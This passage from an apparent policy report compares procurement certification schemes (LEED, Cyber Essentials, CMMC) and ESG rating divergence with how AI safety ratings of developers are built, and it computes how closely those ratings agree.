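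This is the best evidence of the four cases because it compares similar places with and without the requirement. It also meets much of the test for real demand set out earlier, since suppliers paid for training they would otherwise have skipped. But LEED adoption measures how many builders sought a certificate, and buildings with the same certificate can use very different amounts of energy. A developer can collect the cheapest points and skip the ones that would save the most energy.

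A similar spillover in AI would probably come through testers. If several agencies paid for serious tests of how well AI systems resist misuse, more firms would learn to run them, and a bank or hospital could then hire those firms. If sellers could meet the requirement with a policy document, people would mainly learn to write such documents rather than to test systems.

### Cyber Essentials

The British government launched Cyber Essentials, a cybersecurity certification scheme, in 2014 and has required it for some of its contracts since. The scheme covers basic precautions against common attacks, such as firewalls, prompt software updates and limits on user access. To get the standard certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an outside assessor marks it. A more expensive version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests.

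In a 2024 speech, published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said of the Cyber Essentials scheme that "we can now prove that it does" improve security. Her main evidence was that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. According to the NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the figure came from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate.

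The official evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), appeared on the day of the speech. The UK government's summary, on its *Cyber Essentials scheme* page, reports that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including large ones that also use other standards. Some of the findings are users' opinions. For example, CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) reports that 69% of respondents had noticed they were more competitive after certification, and 80% agreed that the certificate can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. CyberSmart sells help with certification, so it benefits from favourable findings. It also reports that the evaluation used an older insurance figure of 80% fewer claims.

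Much of the difference in claims could come from selection, because companies that care about security are more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose that careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones have a 10% chance. If 95% of certified companies are careful, the certified group will make 1.45 claims per 100 companies each year. If 30% of uncertified companies are careful, that group will make 7.3. The certified group would then make 80% fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect.

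Selection would have to be stronger than this to explain the whole 92%, with certified companies about 12.5 times less likely to claim before they applied. That seems unlikely, so the precautions probably prevent some attacks, as one would expect of firewalls and software updates. But the two groups may also hold different kinds of policy. A company that gets free cover with a certificate may forget it has the policy, while a company that bought cover may have done so because it felt exposed.

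The minister also pointed out that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. Here too, a buyer that asks for certificates is probably strict about other things. A more convincing test would compare companies that got certified only because a contract required it with similar companies that bid for contracts without that requirement. The insurer could also check whether companies claim less often after certification than before, if it has covered them for long enough.

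The certificate may work well, but few organisations have one. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* put the number at just over 31,000 in February 2024, or about 0.6% of the more than 5 million that were eligible. Many of those 5 million are one-person businesses with little to protect, so the low share matters less than it might seem. Still, a decade of government contracts had not made the certificate common. Large private buyers may do more. Barclays, Lloyds, Santander UK and other banks have agreed with the NCSC to promote the scheme among their suppliers. A bank can easily ask for a certificate that already exists, which is one advantage of a government scheme over a test that each buyer designs for itself.

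### American defence contractors

The Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies. Many of them keep sensitive but unclassified military information, such as technical drawings, on their own networks. Contracts have required these companies to take 110 security measures, and at first the companies simply stated that they had done so.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found weaknesses at the nine contractors it assessed. Some were very basic, such as failures to enforce strong passwords or fix known vulnerabilities. The auditors had first selected 26 contractors, but only nine had contracts they could use, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). Nine companies are too few to estimate how common the problem was among 200,000, but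 they show that a contractor could sign a statement and still have weak passwords.

*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) treats this episode as a warning for AI purchasing. The parallel is close because most of the federal AI requirements described earlier also rely on documents the seller supplies.

The department responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). After contractors complained about the cost, it simplified the programme to three levels. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes these levels in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). At level 1, a company that handles only routine contract information checks itself against 15 measures every year. At level 2, a company checks itself against the 110 measures every three years, or hires an accredited outside firm to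 do so if the information is defence-related. At level 3, for the most critical information, government assessors check the 110 measures and 24 more.

Schoemaker reports that the department estimates outside assessment and certification would cost about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for self-assessment. Neither figure includes the cost of the security measures themselves. A small machine shop that sells $500,000 of parts to the military at a profit of 8% earns $40,000 from them, so outside assessment would take nearly all of that profit. About three-quarters of defence contractors are small businesses.

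There were also too few assessors. The department expected around 78,000 suppliers to need an outside assessment every three years, or about 26,000 a year. By December 2025 the programme had authorised 92 assessment firms, according to GAO. Each firm would have had to complete more than 280 assessments a year, or more than one every working day.

Outside assessment was due to become a widespread condition of new contracts on 10 November 2026, but the Department of War suspended it on 13 July. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cited "prohibitive compliance costs" that it said were driving innovative companies out of defence work, and announced a 60-day review. Until further notice, officials may ask bidders only for self-assessments. The DoD CIO's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, which puts the suspension into effect, also tells officials to remove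 outside assessments from contracts that already include them. This applies even to level 3, where the assessors work for the government and the information is the most sensitive. The department still plans to carry out some inspections itself.

The suspension divided opinion. Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard. The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The comments came from contractors, who would save money from the pause. Kirsten Davies, the current chief information officer, wants a programme that relies less on assessments at a single point in time. By late October her task force had outlined some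 short- and medium-term steps, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported, but there was still no replacement for outside assessment.

The main threat to a dishonest contractor is the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance, so a company can't protect itself by choosing not to check whether its claims are true. Employees know about problems such as weak passwords, and those who report a fraud can receive a share of the money. The Justice Department has used the law in cybersecurity cases. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) drew on the office's audits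 and its work supporting those investigations.

The size of the penalty matters less if nobody is likely to discover the fraud. Suppose proper security would cost a contractor $200,000 and a false statement would cost it $4 million if the government found out. A contractor that cares only about money will pay for the security if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 5%. Outside assessments would have raised that chance for thousands of companies.

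### When a requirement changes the product

Lipner concluded that the government was not a large enough customer to change how vendors built their operating systems. A vendor in 1990 could ignore B2 and still sell to every bank in the country. The buyer's share of the market clearly matters, but a large share does not guarantee compliance. Many defence contractors depend on the Pentagon for most of their sales, and some of them still neglected their passwords. A dominant buyer may also depend on its suppliers, and the Pentagon gave up outside assessment partly because it feared losing suppliers.

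The Californian cities were small buyers, but they had an effect beyond their own buildings. Some private developers already had reasons to want green buildings, and the cities made them easier to get. In the 1980s, hardly any private companies wanted security labels, however easy they were to buy. Buyer-side safety is more like green buildings, because private customers have some reason to want it. As with security labels, they have less reason to want safeguards against weapons misuse, so the government would probably have to provide most of the demand for those itself. Schoemaker puts federal contracts for AI at $3.3 billion in 2022, but the leading developers now sell mainly to companies and consumers.

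The prospect of exceptions weakens a requirement even before officials grant any. In January 2025 senior Pentagon officials gained the power to waive CMMC assessments, and GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the whole programme. The suspension has worked much like a waiver for everyone. Contractors that had already paid for an outside assessment spent money that rivals saved by waiting. The next time the department announces a deadline, some contractors will wait to see whether it holds.

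Standards also need to keep up with the products. The Orange Book came out of work on shared mainframes, and its labels suited the networked computers of the 1990s badly. CMMC has a milder version of the problem, because its 110 measures still come from a standard that the government's standards institute last updated in January 2021 and replaced in May 2024. The organisations that train assessors told GAO they could need up to a year to revise their materials after any change. CMMC certificates last three years, and an AI developer may release several new models in that time. A certificate for a model would therefore need to expire much sooner, or lapse whenever the developer makes a change serious enough to require notice under the GSA clause.

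Low cost helps a requirement survive, as Cyber Essentials has for more than a decade. But the easiest way to cut a requirement's cost is to check less, as the Pentagon has now done by returning to self-assessment. Schoemaker recommends reserving expensive audits for the highest-risk systems. The Pentagon had already moved in this direction when it cut the number of suppliers that would need an audit from about 221,000 to 78,000, but that was still far more than the assessors could handle.

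AI may be easier in this respect because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, and they are rich. The most expensive CMMC assessment would cost an estimated $117,768, a trivial expense for a leading AI developer, though a serious one for a machine shop. A strict requirement that applied only to leading developers would face weaker objections about cost and need far fewer assessors. But if one of them refused to comply, the government would have few other suppliers.

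## Why ESG ratings of the same company disagree

A buyer that can't afford to test products itself could require an outside rating, for instance by buying only from AI developers graded B or better. Sellers would then have a reason to improve whatever the rater looks at. But if another rater would grade the same sellers quite differently, the choice of rater may decide who wins the contract.

ESG ratings score a company's environmental, social and governance record, and agencies have long given the same company different ratings. Investors use the ratings to learn, for example, how much a company pollutes or how it treats its workers. The first ESG rating agency opened in 1983, and several agencies now rate thousands of companies each.

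### How far apart the ratings are

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The agencies were KLD, MSCI, Moody's ESG, Refinitiv, S&P Global and Sustainalytics. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they don't rise or fall together at all. Agreement was weakest on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, although much of governance concerns public facts such as who sits on the board.

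Sustainalytics' ratings agreed most closely with those of the other agencies, but a company in its top 10% could still score below average at another agency.

Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, have a correlation of about 0.99. Credit agencies all try to predict the same thing, the chance that a borrower will default, and they work from accounts that follow mature standards. They also learn from their mistakes, because everyone eventually sees who defaulted. ESG agencies define good performance differently, and no later event shows which of them was right. AI safety ratings are more like ESG ratings in this respect, at least for the safety properties that buyers can't verify even after purchase.

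Companies usually pay for their own credit ratings, but investors pay for most ESG ratings, so a company can't cause the disagreement by shopping around for a generous agency. Raters may be more honest when they aren't paid by the companies they rate, but they still disagree.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Berg and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement. Agencies can cover different subjects (scope divergence), assess the same subject in different ways (measurement divergence), or give it different weights (weight divergence).

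Suppose agencies A and B score the same company out of 100. Agency A gives equal weight to lobbying and labour practices, which it judges by staff turnover. A's rating stays at 50, but B's depends on how its method differs from A's.

| How B differs from A | Labour practices | Lobbying | A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: B ignores lobbying | Both give 80 | A gives 20 | (80 + 20) / 2 = 50 | 80 |
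| Measurement: B judges labour practices by court cases | A gives 80, B gives 40 | Both give 20 | (80 + 20) / 2 = 50 | (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 |
| Weight: B counts labour practices three times as much as lobbying | Both give 80 | Both give 20 | (80 + 20) / 2 = 50 | (3 × 80 + 20) / 4 = 65 |

An investor can correct for weight divergence by applying her own weights to the agencies' indicator scores. She can't correct for scope divergence this way if one agency collected no data on an issue such as lobbying. Measurement divergence is harder still, because she has to decide, for example, whether staff turnover or court cases are a better measure of how the company treats its workers.

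To find out how much each source of disagreement matters, the researchers obtained all 709 indicators behind the six ratings. Moody's ESG used only 38 of them and Refinitiv used 282, so the researchers sorted them into 64 common categories, such as water or child labour. They scored each agency in each category by averaging its indicators, and estimated the weights that best reproduced the agency's final ratings from those scores. These weighted sums explained 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and at least 90% for each of the other agencies.

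This let them split the difference Δ between two agencies' ratings of a company into three parts:

Δ = Δ(scope) + Δ(measurement) + Δ(weight)

The scope part comes from categories that only one of the two agencies covers. To find the measurement part, the researchers applied the same weights to both agencies' scores in the categories they share, so any gap must come from the scores themselves. The weight part is the remaining difference. Scope's contribution, for example, is Cov(Δ(scope), Δ) / Var(Δ), which measures how closely the scope part follows the total difference across all 924 companies. The three contributions add up to 100%.

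Across the 15 pairs of agencies, measurement contributed an average of 56% of the divergence, scope 38% and weight 6%. These shares varied between pairs. For KLD and MSCI, scope contributed 81%, probably because MSCI owns both ratings and uses similar data for them.

The split depends partly on how the researchers drew the categories. They put water recycling and exposure to water shortages in the same category, so two agencies that asked different questions about water would appear to disagree about measurement. If the researchers had treated only identical indicators as shared, all of the divergence would have counted as scope. With another statistical method, scope contributed as much as measurement, and weight still contributed little. The finding that weight contributes little is therefore more reliable than the exact ratio of scope to measurement.

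Some of the measurement divergence is hard to explain as a difference of interpretation. Anyone can look up whether a company's chair is also its chief executive, yet the agencies' scores on this had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, the correlation between Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG was negative, so companies that scored higher with one tended to score lower with the other.

If AI safety scores behave the same way, a purchasing committee could decide how to weight each safety property and still leave most of the disagreement between scores in place. It would do better to specify how to measure each property.

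### The rater effect

Measurement divergence is partly systematic. An agency that gives a company a good score in one category tends to give it good scores in the others, which Berg and colleagues call the rater effect. Psychologists have found the same tendency, known as the halo effect, in other kinds of evaluation: a teacher who admires a pupil's essays may grade her spelling more generously.

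The researchers tested whether an agency's overall view of a company affects the scores it gives that company in each category. The company and category alone explained 47% of the variation in category scores. Including each agency's overall view of each company raised the figure to 62%.

"Aggregate Confusion" doesn't establish why an agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others, but it suggests two possible causes. One is that analysts often specialise in companies rather than subjects, so an analyst who thinks well of a company may carry that impression from labour practices to water use. The other is that some agencies won't give a good score on an indicator if the company left the corresponding question blank. A company that ignores questionnaires would then lose marks in many categories, however well it behaved.

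The rater effect matters because an error shared across categories doesn't cancel out in the average. Suppose an agency averages ten category scores, each with an independent error of about 5 points. Some scores will be too high and others too low, so the average will typically be off by only about 1.6 points. But if the analyst's good opinion of the company adds 5 points to every category, the average will be 5 points too high. An assessor who admires an AI developer's research could likewise rate its security too highly.

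This effect may also help explain why weights matter so little. When an agency's category scores rise and fall together, changing their weights barely changes the total. At S&P Global, a tenth of the categories were enough to explain 75% of the rating.

### More information, more disagreement

Making companies disclose more, so that agencies have less to guess, may not reduce disagreement. In *Why is corporate virtue in the eye of the beholder?*, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found that agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. The result held when the researchers followed the same companies over time. It also held when they compared how disagreement changed at companies that new laws forced to disclose with how it changed at companies the laws did not affect.

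Rating agencies may disagree more about a company when it discloses more, even as each agency's judgment improves. When a company publishes nothing about workplace accidents, agencies have little choice but to apply a standard rule for missing data, such as a score of zero. If it publishes an accident rate, each agency has to decide whether that rate is good by industry standards, and whether a recent fall reflects better safety or fewer hours worked.

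Agencies also disagreed more about outcomes than about policies. It is easier to agree on whether a company has a safety policy than on whether its workers are safe. Serafeim, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that ESG measurement has mostly covered companies' activities rather than outcomes.

A buyer can therefore easily get raters to agree by asking about paperwork, as the federal AI purchasing rules often do. Two officials will rarely disagree about whether a model card exists, but a model can have one and still be unsafe.

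### Ratings that change after the fact

Even a single agency's rating of a company for a given year may change later. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compares two downloads of Refinitiv's scores for 2011 to 2017, one from September 2018 and one from two years later. In between, Refinitiv changed its method and applied the new one to past years. The median score was 18% lower in the later version, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the top tenth stayed there.

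Refinitiv had announced that change, but it also revised old scores without telling the public. The researchers compared two downloads made six weeks apart in early 2021 and found that 86% of the historical scores had changed, though by smaller amounts. The underlying data had changed for only 6% of companies, so most of the revisions came from the way Refinitiv combined the data into scores.

The revisions also made the ratings look more useful to investors. In the rewritten data, companies with higher environmental and social scores went on to earn better returns, by 0.94 percentage points a year for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in the score. The original data showed no such link. Investors could not have earned these extra returns by using the rewritten scores, because those scores did not exist at the time.

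Berg, Fabisik and Sautner think Refinitiv's incentives are a plausible explanation, because investors choose between agencies partly by how well their scores predict returns. The evidence for a motive is circumstantial. The new method gave companies zero, instead of half marks, for any figure they failed to report. If companies that reported more also happened to earn better returns in those years, the new rule could have created the link between scores and returns without anyone intending it. Still, the incentive exists, so a rater paid by its users may also have reasons to bias its scores.

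In January 2021 Refinitiv began selling an additional subscription to a record of its scores as they stood on past dates. A buyer who relies on a rating needs a similar record, because a losing bidder could challenge an award two years later, when the score that decided it might no longer be in the rater's database.

### What disagreement does to incentives

Disagreement between raters reduces the reward for improvement. Suppose better accident prevention would cost a company $1 million. If every customer used a rating that reflected the improvement, the company would earn an extra $1.5 million in profit before that cost. If only half of its customers by value used such a rating, it would earn an extra $750,000 and lose money on the improvement. Berg and colleagues expect companies to underinvest because a better score from one agency may not bring a better score from another.

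A company can also collect several ratings and truthfully advertise the best one without improving anything. Suppose six raters score companies on a bell curve, and each pair of raters has the average correlation of 0.54. The best score for a company of average quality would then be about 0.86 standard deviations above the mean, higher than roughly 80% of the scores that rater gives.

A buyer can prevent this by naming the rating in the tender, before sellers know which score will favour them. But sellers will then concentrate on that rater's indicators. Similarly, Berg and colleagues warn that a chief executive whose pay is tied to a rating might "hit the target" but "miss the point".

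### The case for letting raters disagree

Three of these researchers don't want raters to be forced to agree. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) treat each rating as a mixture of a company's true performance and noise. They used the other agencies' ratings to predict each agency's score, and found that the agencies were measuring something in common. They estimate that noise makes up more than 60% of a rating, but that the rest is useful information. Correcting for the noise more than doubled the link between ratings and share returns.

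The evidence from returns is disputed. Alves, Krueger and van Dijk (2025) found very little relationship between seven agencies' ratings and the returns of more than 16,000 stocks in 48 countries from 2001 to 2020. Returns are also an odd test of whether a company treats its workers well. The common element in the ratings is better evidence that they contain a signal, although agencies that read the same company reports may make the same mistakes.

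Berg, Jay and colleagues argue that a standard rating would "set in stone an imperfect measure", which companies could learn to manipulate and nobody would have much reason to improve. The Orange Book's security labels outlasted their usefulness in much the same way. A company also finds it harder to game six raters than one.

People also differ in their values. Some care most about climate change and others about discrimination, so no formula for combining the two will suit everyone, and a standard formula would impose one set of trade-offs. Most agencies more or less add up weighted scores, so a company can treat one group worse and another better and keep the same rating. If an AI rating worked this way, excellent data protection could make up for weak safeguards against weapons misuse.

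These arguments are strong for scope and weight, where disagreement often reflects differences in what people want to know, but weaker for measurement. If two agencies disagree about whether one person holds two jobs, at least one is wrong, and investors don't benefit from having both answers.

The researchers would instead standardise what companies disclose, and require agencies to explain their methods and sort their indicators into common categories. They expect this to remove disagreements about facts but not disagreements of opinion. Christensen and colleagues found that laws requiring disclosure increased disagreement, which gives some reason to doubt this. But those laws made companies disclose more, which is different from making them all count accidents the same way.

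Diverse ratings are less useful to a government buyer than to an investor, who can pick the agency closest to her own values. The government buyer has to judge every bidder by the same criteria. It could still follow the advice that *Aggregate Confusion* gives investors, which is to get indicator scores from several raters and apply one's own scope and weights. When the researchers built new ratings with consistent scope and weights for a 2020 draft of the paper, the correlations between agencies rose. The buyer would still have to investigate the indicators on which the raters disagreed.

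### What the EU regulates and what it leaves alone

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which has applied since 2 July 2026, similarly lets agencies choose their own methods but requires them to explain their choices. Its preamble states that it "should not interfere with ESG rating methodologies or the content of ESG ratings", because different methods serve different users and encourage competition.

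| Source of disagreement | What agencies must explain | What they still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the rating covers risks to the company, its effects on the world, or both | Which subjects to cover |
| Measurement | Methods, main assumptions and limits of the data | Which indicators to use |
| Weight | The weights of the environmental, social and governance scores in any combined rating | What those weights are |

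The duty to publish weights is the most precise of these, but weights caused only 6% of the divergence. Explanations of method should help more, if they are detailed enough to show that one agency counts court cases and another counts staff turnover. That detail may be limited because the regulation lets agencies withhold sensitive business information. The European Commission's more specific disclosure rules appeared only on 28 July, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026).

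Rated companies gain the right to check the data behind their rating and point out factual errors. This could remove some of the most obvious mistakes, such as a wrong entry for the chair of the board. Companies are not allowed to influence the method or the result, but they have more reason to report errors that lower their rating than ones that raise it.

To limit conflicts of interest, the regulation also bars an agency from offering consulting, auditing or credit ratings through the legal entity that issues its ESG ratings. An agency might otherwise rate a company too generously because the company also buys its advice. Companies may still pay for their own ratings.

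Agencies need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which can inspect and fine them. ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* sets a deadline of 2 November 2026 for applications from medium and large agencies, which may keep operating while they wait. Small agencies can use a lighter regime for three years. ESMA normally has 90 working days to decide on a complete application, so many decisions will probably come in 2027. It is too early to tell whether the new disclosures reduce disagreement.

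The regulation exempts ratings developed only for certification and ratings that non-profits publish for free for non-commercial purposes. A law for AI safety ratings with the same exemptions would not cover any free scorecard from a donor-funded group, even if governments had begun to award contracts based on it.

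## How AI safety ratings are built and how far they agree

AI safety ratings are newer than ESG ratings and cover far fewer companies. Four of the best known score AI developers, mainly on what the developers have published. A fifth scores AI systems on how they respond to test questions.

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on the American school scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

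*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, is a narrower rating that covers published safety policies. Researchers from the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%.

The other two company ratings come from overlapping groups of academics. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured how much 13 developers disclose about subjects ranging from training data to energy use. The index rates openness, though some of the disclosures concern risks and safeguards. IBM got 95 out of 100, and the average was 41. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence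 that 16 companies had kept their promises to the US government, such as testing models before release. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

The test-based rating is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, AILuminate grades chat systems by how often they give unacceptable answers on 12 subjects, including weapons, suicide and privacy.

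### From evidence to grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. They used public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. A domain's score is the average of its reviewers' grades, and the final score is the average of the six domain scores.

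This method lets an expert give a serious incident more weight than a missing document. But the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check how the expert reached a judgment. The letter grade for a borderline score can also be unclear. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its results table and as a C+ in its text. If a ministry accepted only bidders with a C+ or better, OpenAI could not tell whether it was eligible.

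Stelling and colleagues left less to individual judgment. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four areas that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully it covers the subject. One criterion is that the company states the greatest risk it would accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Firm commitments score higher than wording such as "we may consider". A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score only 51%.

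SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can see which sentence lost it marks. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The score may be fair, but the EU's rules for ESG rating agencies try to separate advice from rating to avoid this kind of doubt.

The two academic studies use yes-or-no questions. Wan and colleagues asked 100 questions about each company, and two people scoring separately agreed on 89% of the answers. Wang and colleagues based their 30 questions on the wording of the White House commitments, and their scorers agreed on only 76%. Much of that wording was vague, such as a promise of "empowering trust and safety teams". One odd result was that companies that make no audio or images could get full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated audio and images, which was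 worth 4 of the 30 points.

For AILuminate, MLCommons keeps 12,000 prompts private for the official test and publishes another 12,000 for practice. It uses other AI models to evaluate the answers. Every grade except "Excellent" depends on how a system compares with a reference, which MLCommons built from two small open models that did well. If the reference gives unacceptable answers to 2% of prompts, a system gets "Very Good" if its own failure rate is below 1%, "Good" if it is 1 to 3%, "Fair" if it is above 3% and "Poor" if it is above 6%. "Excellent" always requires a rate below 0.1%. A "Good" system is therefore about as safe as its competitors, which may not be safe enough for a particular buyer.

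### What the scores rest on

The raters' methods allow rough estimates of how much of each score comes from documents, from companies' answers and from tests.

| Rating | Published documents | Company answers | Tested behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | 70–85% | 10–25% | 7% |
| SaferAI | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Transparency Index | 46% | 54% | 0% |
| White House study | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AILuminate | 0% | 0% | 100% |

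In the AI Safety Index, four of the nine indicators for current harms are test results. Current harms make up one-sixth of the grade, so tests make up about 7% of it if all indicators in a domain count equally. The survey mostly covers whistleblowing, outside testing and the use of models inside the company. Seven indicators cover these subjects or whether the company answered the survey, and together they make up about 24% of the grade. Reviewers also had public evidence on most of these indicators, so the survey's real share is probably lower. The "published documents" for this index include news reports and lawsuits, which companies don't control.

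Seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index wrote reports answering the researchers' questions. The researchers compiled the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent.

### How far the raters agree

The next table lists every company with at least two scores. It leaves out AILuminate because the named results cover models from 2024, and MLCommons gave the leading developers' main models only two grades ("Very Good" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "Good" for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The test scores are instead the HELM AIR scores listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). HELM AIR is a Stanford benchmark that draws on government regulations and company policies. The Transparency Index figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

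| Company | AI Safety Index (June 2026) | SaferAI (2025), % | Transparency Index (2025) | White House study (Dec 2024), % | HELM AIR (Nov 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34 | 46 | 80 | 0.90 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33 | 35 | 83 | 0.93 |
| Google | 2.01 | 20 | 41 | 77 | 0.74 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21 | 31 | 67 | 0.71 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | – | – | – | 0.55 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | – | 26 | – | 0.79 |
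| xAI | 0.65 | 16 | 14 | – | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | 32 | – | 0.48 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | 18 | – | – |
| Amazon | – | 18 | 39 | 67 | – |
| Microsoft | – | 18 | – | 73 | – |
| Nvidia | – | 16 | – | 50 | – |
| IBM | – | – | 95 | 53 | – |
| Cohere | – | 8 | – | 43 | – |

A rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order companies, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). To compare the AI Safety Index with the Transparency Index, we rank the eight companies that have both scores from 1 to 8 on each index, then square the difference *d* between each company's two ranks.

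| Company | AI Safety Index rank | Transparency Index rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 18. Spearman's formula for *n* companies then gives the correlation:

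1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) = 0.79

The other correlations below use the same method, with the number of shared companies in brackets. Companies with equal scores each get the average of their ranks, which requires a small correction to the formula.

| | SaferAI | Transparency Index | White House study | HELM AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | 0.90 (5) | 0.79 (8) | 0.80 (4) | 0.81 (8) |
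| SaferAI | | 0.54 (6) | 0.86 (8) | 0.80 (5) |
| Transparency Index | | | −0.26 (6) | 0.61 (7) |
| White House study | | | | 1.00 (4) |

The six correlations between the company ratings average about 0.6. This is close to the average of 0.54 for ESG ratings, but the ESG figure covers 924 companies and each of these correlations covers at most eight. With only four companies, two unrelated raters would reach a correlation of at least 0.80 one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders correlate that closely with any given ranking. A single company can also change a result substantially. Without IBM, the correlation between the Transparency Index and the White House study rises from −0.26 to 0.31.

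The ratings also date from different times, so some of their apparent disagreement may reflect real changes at the companies. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. SaferAI scored an Anthropic policy from May 2025 that the company has since replaced.

The ratings agree partly because they share inputs. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, and it includes HELM AIR among its 37 indicators.

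The raters agree most about which companies belong near the top and the bottom. Anthropic is well above xAI in all four columns that include both companies. The ratings are less helpful to a buyer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI, because Anthropic does better in three columns and OpenAI in two.

### Why the raters disagree

IBM's scores suggest that much of the disagreement comes from scope. IBM earned all 34 of the Transparency Index's points for disclosing what went into its model, including data, computing power and water use, but few of these points concern safety. In the White House study, IBM got no marks for protecting its model from theft. The two studies share two authors and much of their method, so their low correlation probably has little to do with who did the judging.

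DeepSeek also ranks higher for transparency than for safety. It earned points in the Transparency Index by letting anyone download its model and by describing how the model works, but the AI Safety Index gave it an F for risk assessment.

Stelling and colleagues give a similar explanation for putting Meta just above Google DeepMind when other raters do the opposite. They say Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring, while other raters also count safety research and model cards. But scope can't be the whole explanation, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded the frameworks on the same SaferAI indicators and gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. That looks like a difference in measurement, though the companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments and SaferAI had scored them only one percentage point apart.

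Outside testing is a better example of measurement divergence. A company gets a point in the Transparency Index for naming the outside parties it hires to evaluate risks. The Future of Life Institute also asked companies about financial ties to their testers, and its report treats payment by the developer as a limit on a tester's independence. A company that names a tester it pays could therefore do well in the Transparency Index and less well with the Institute.

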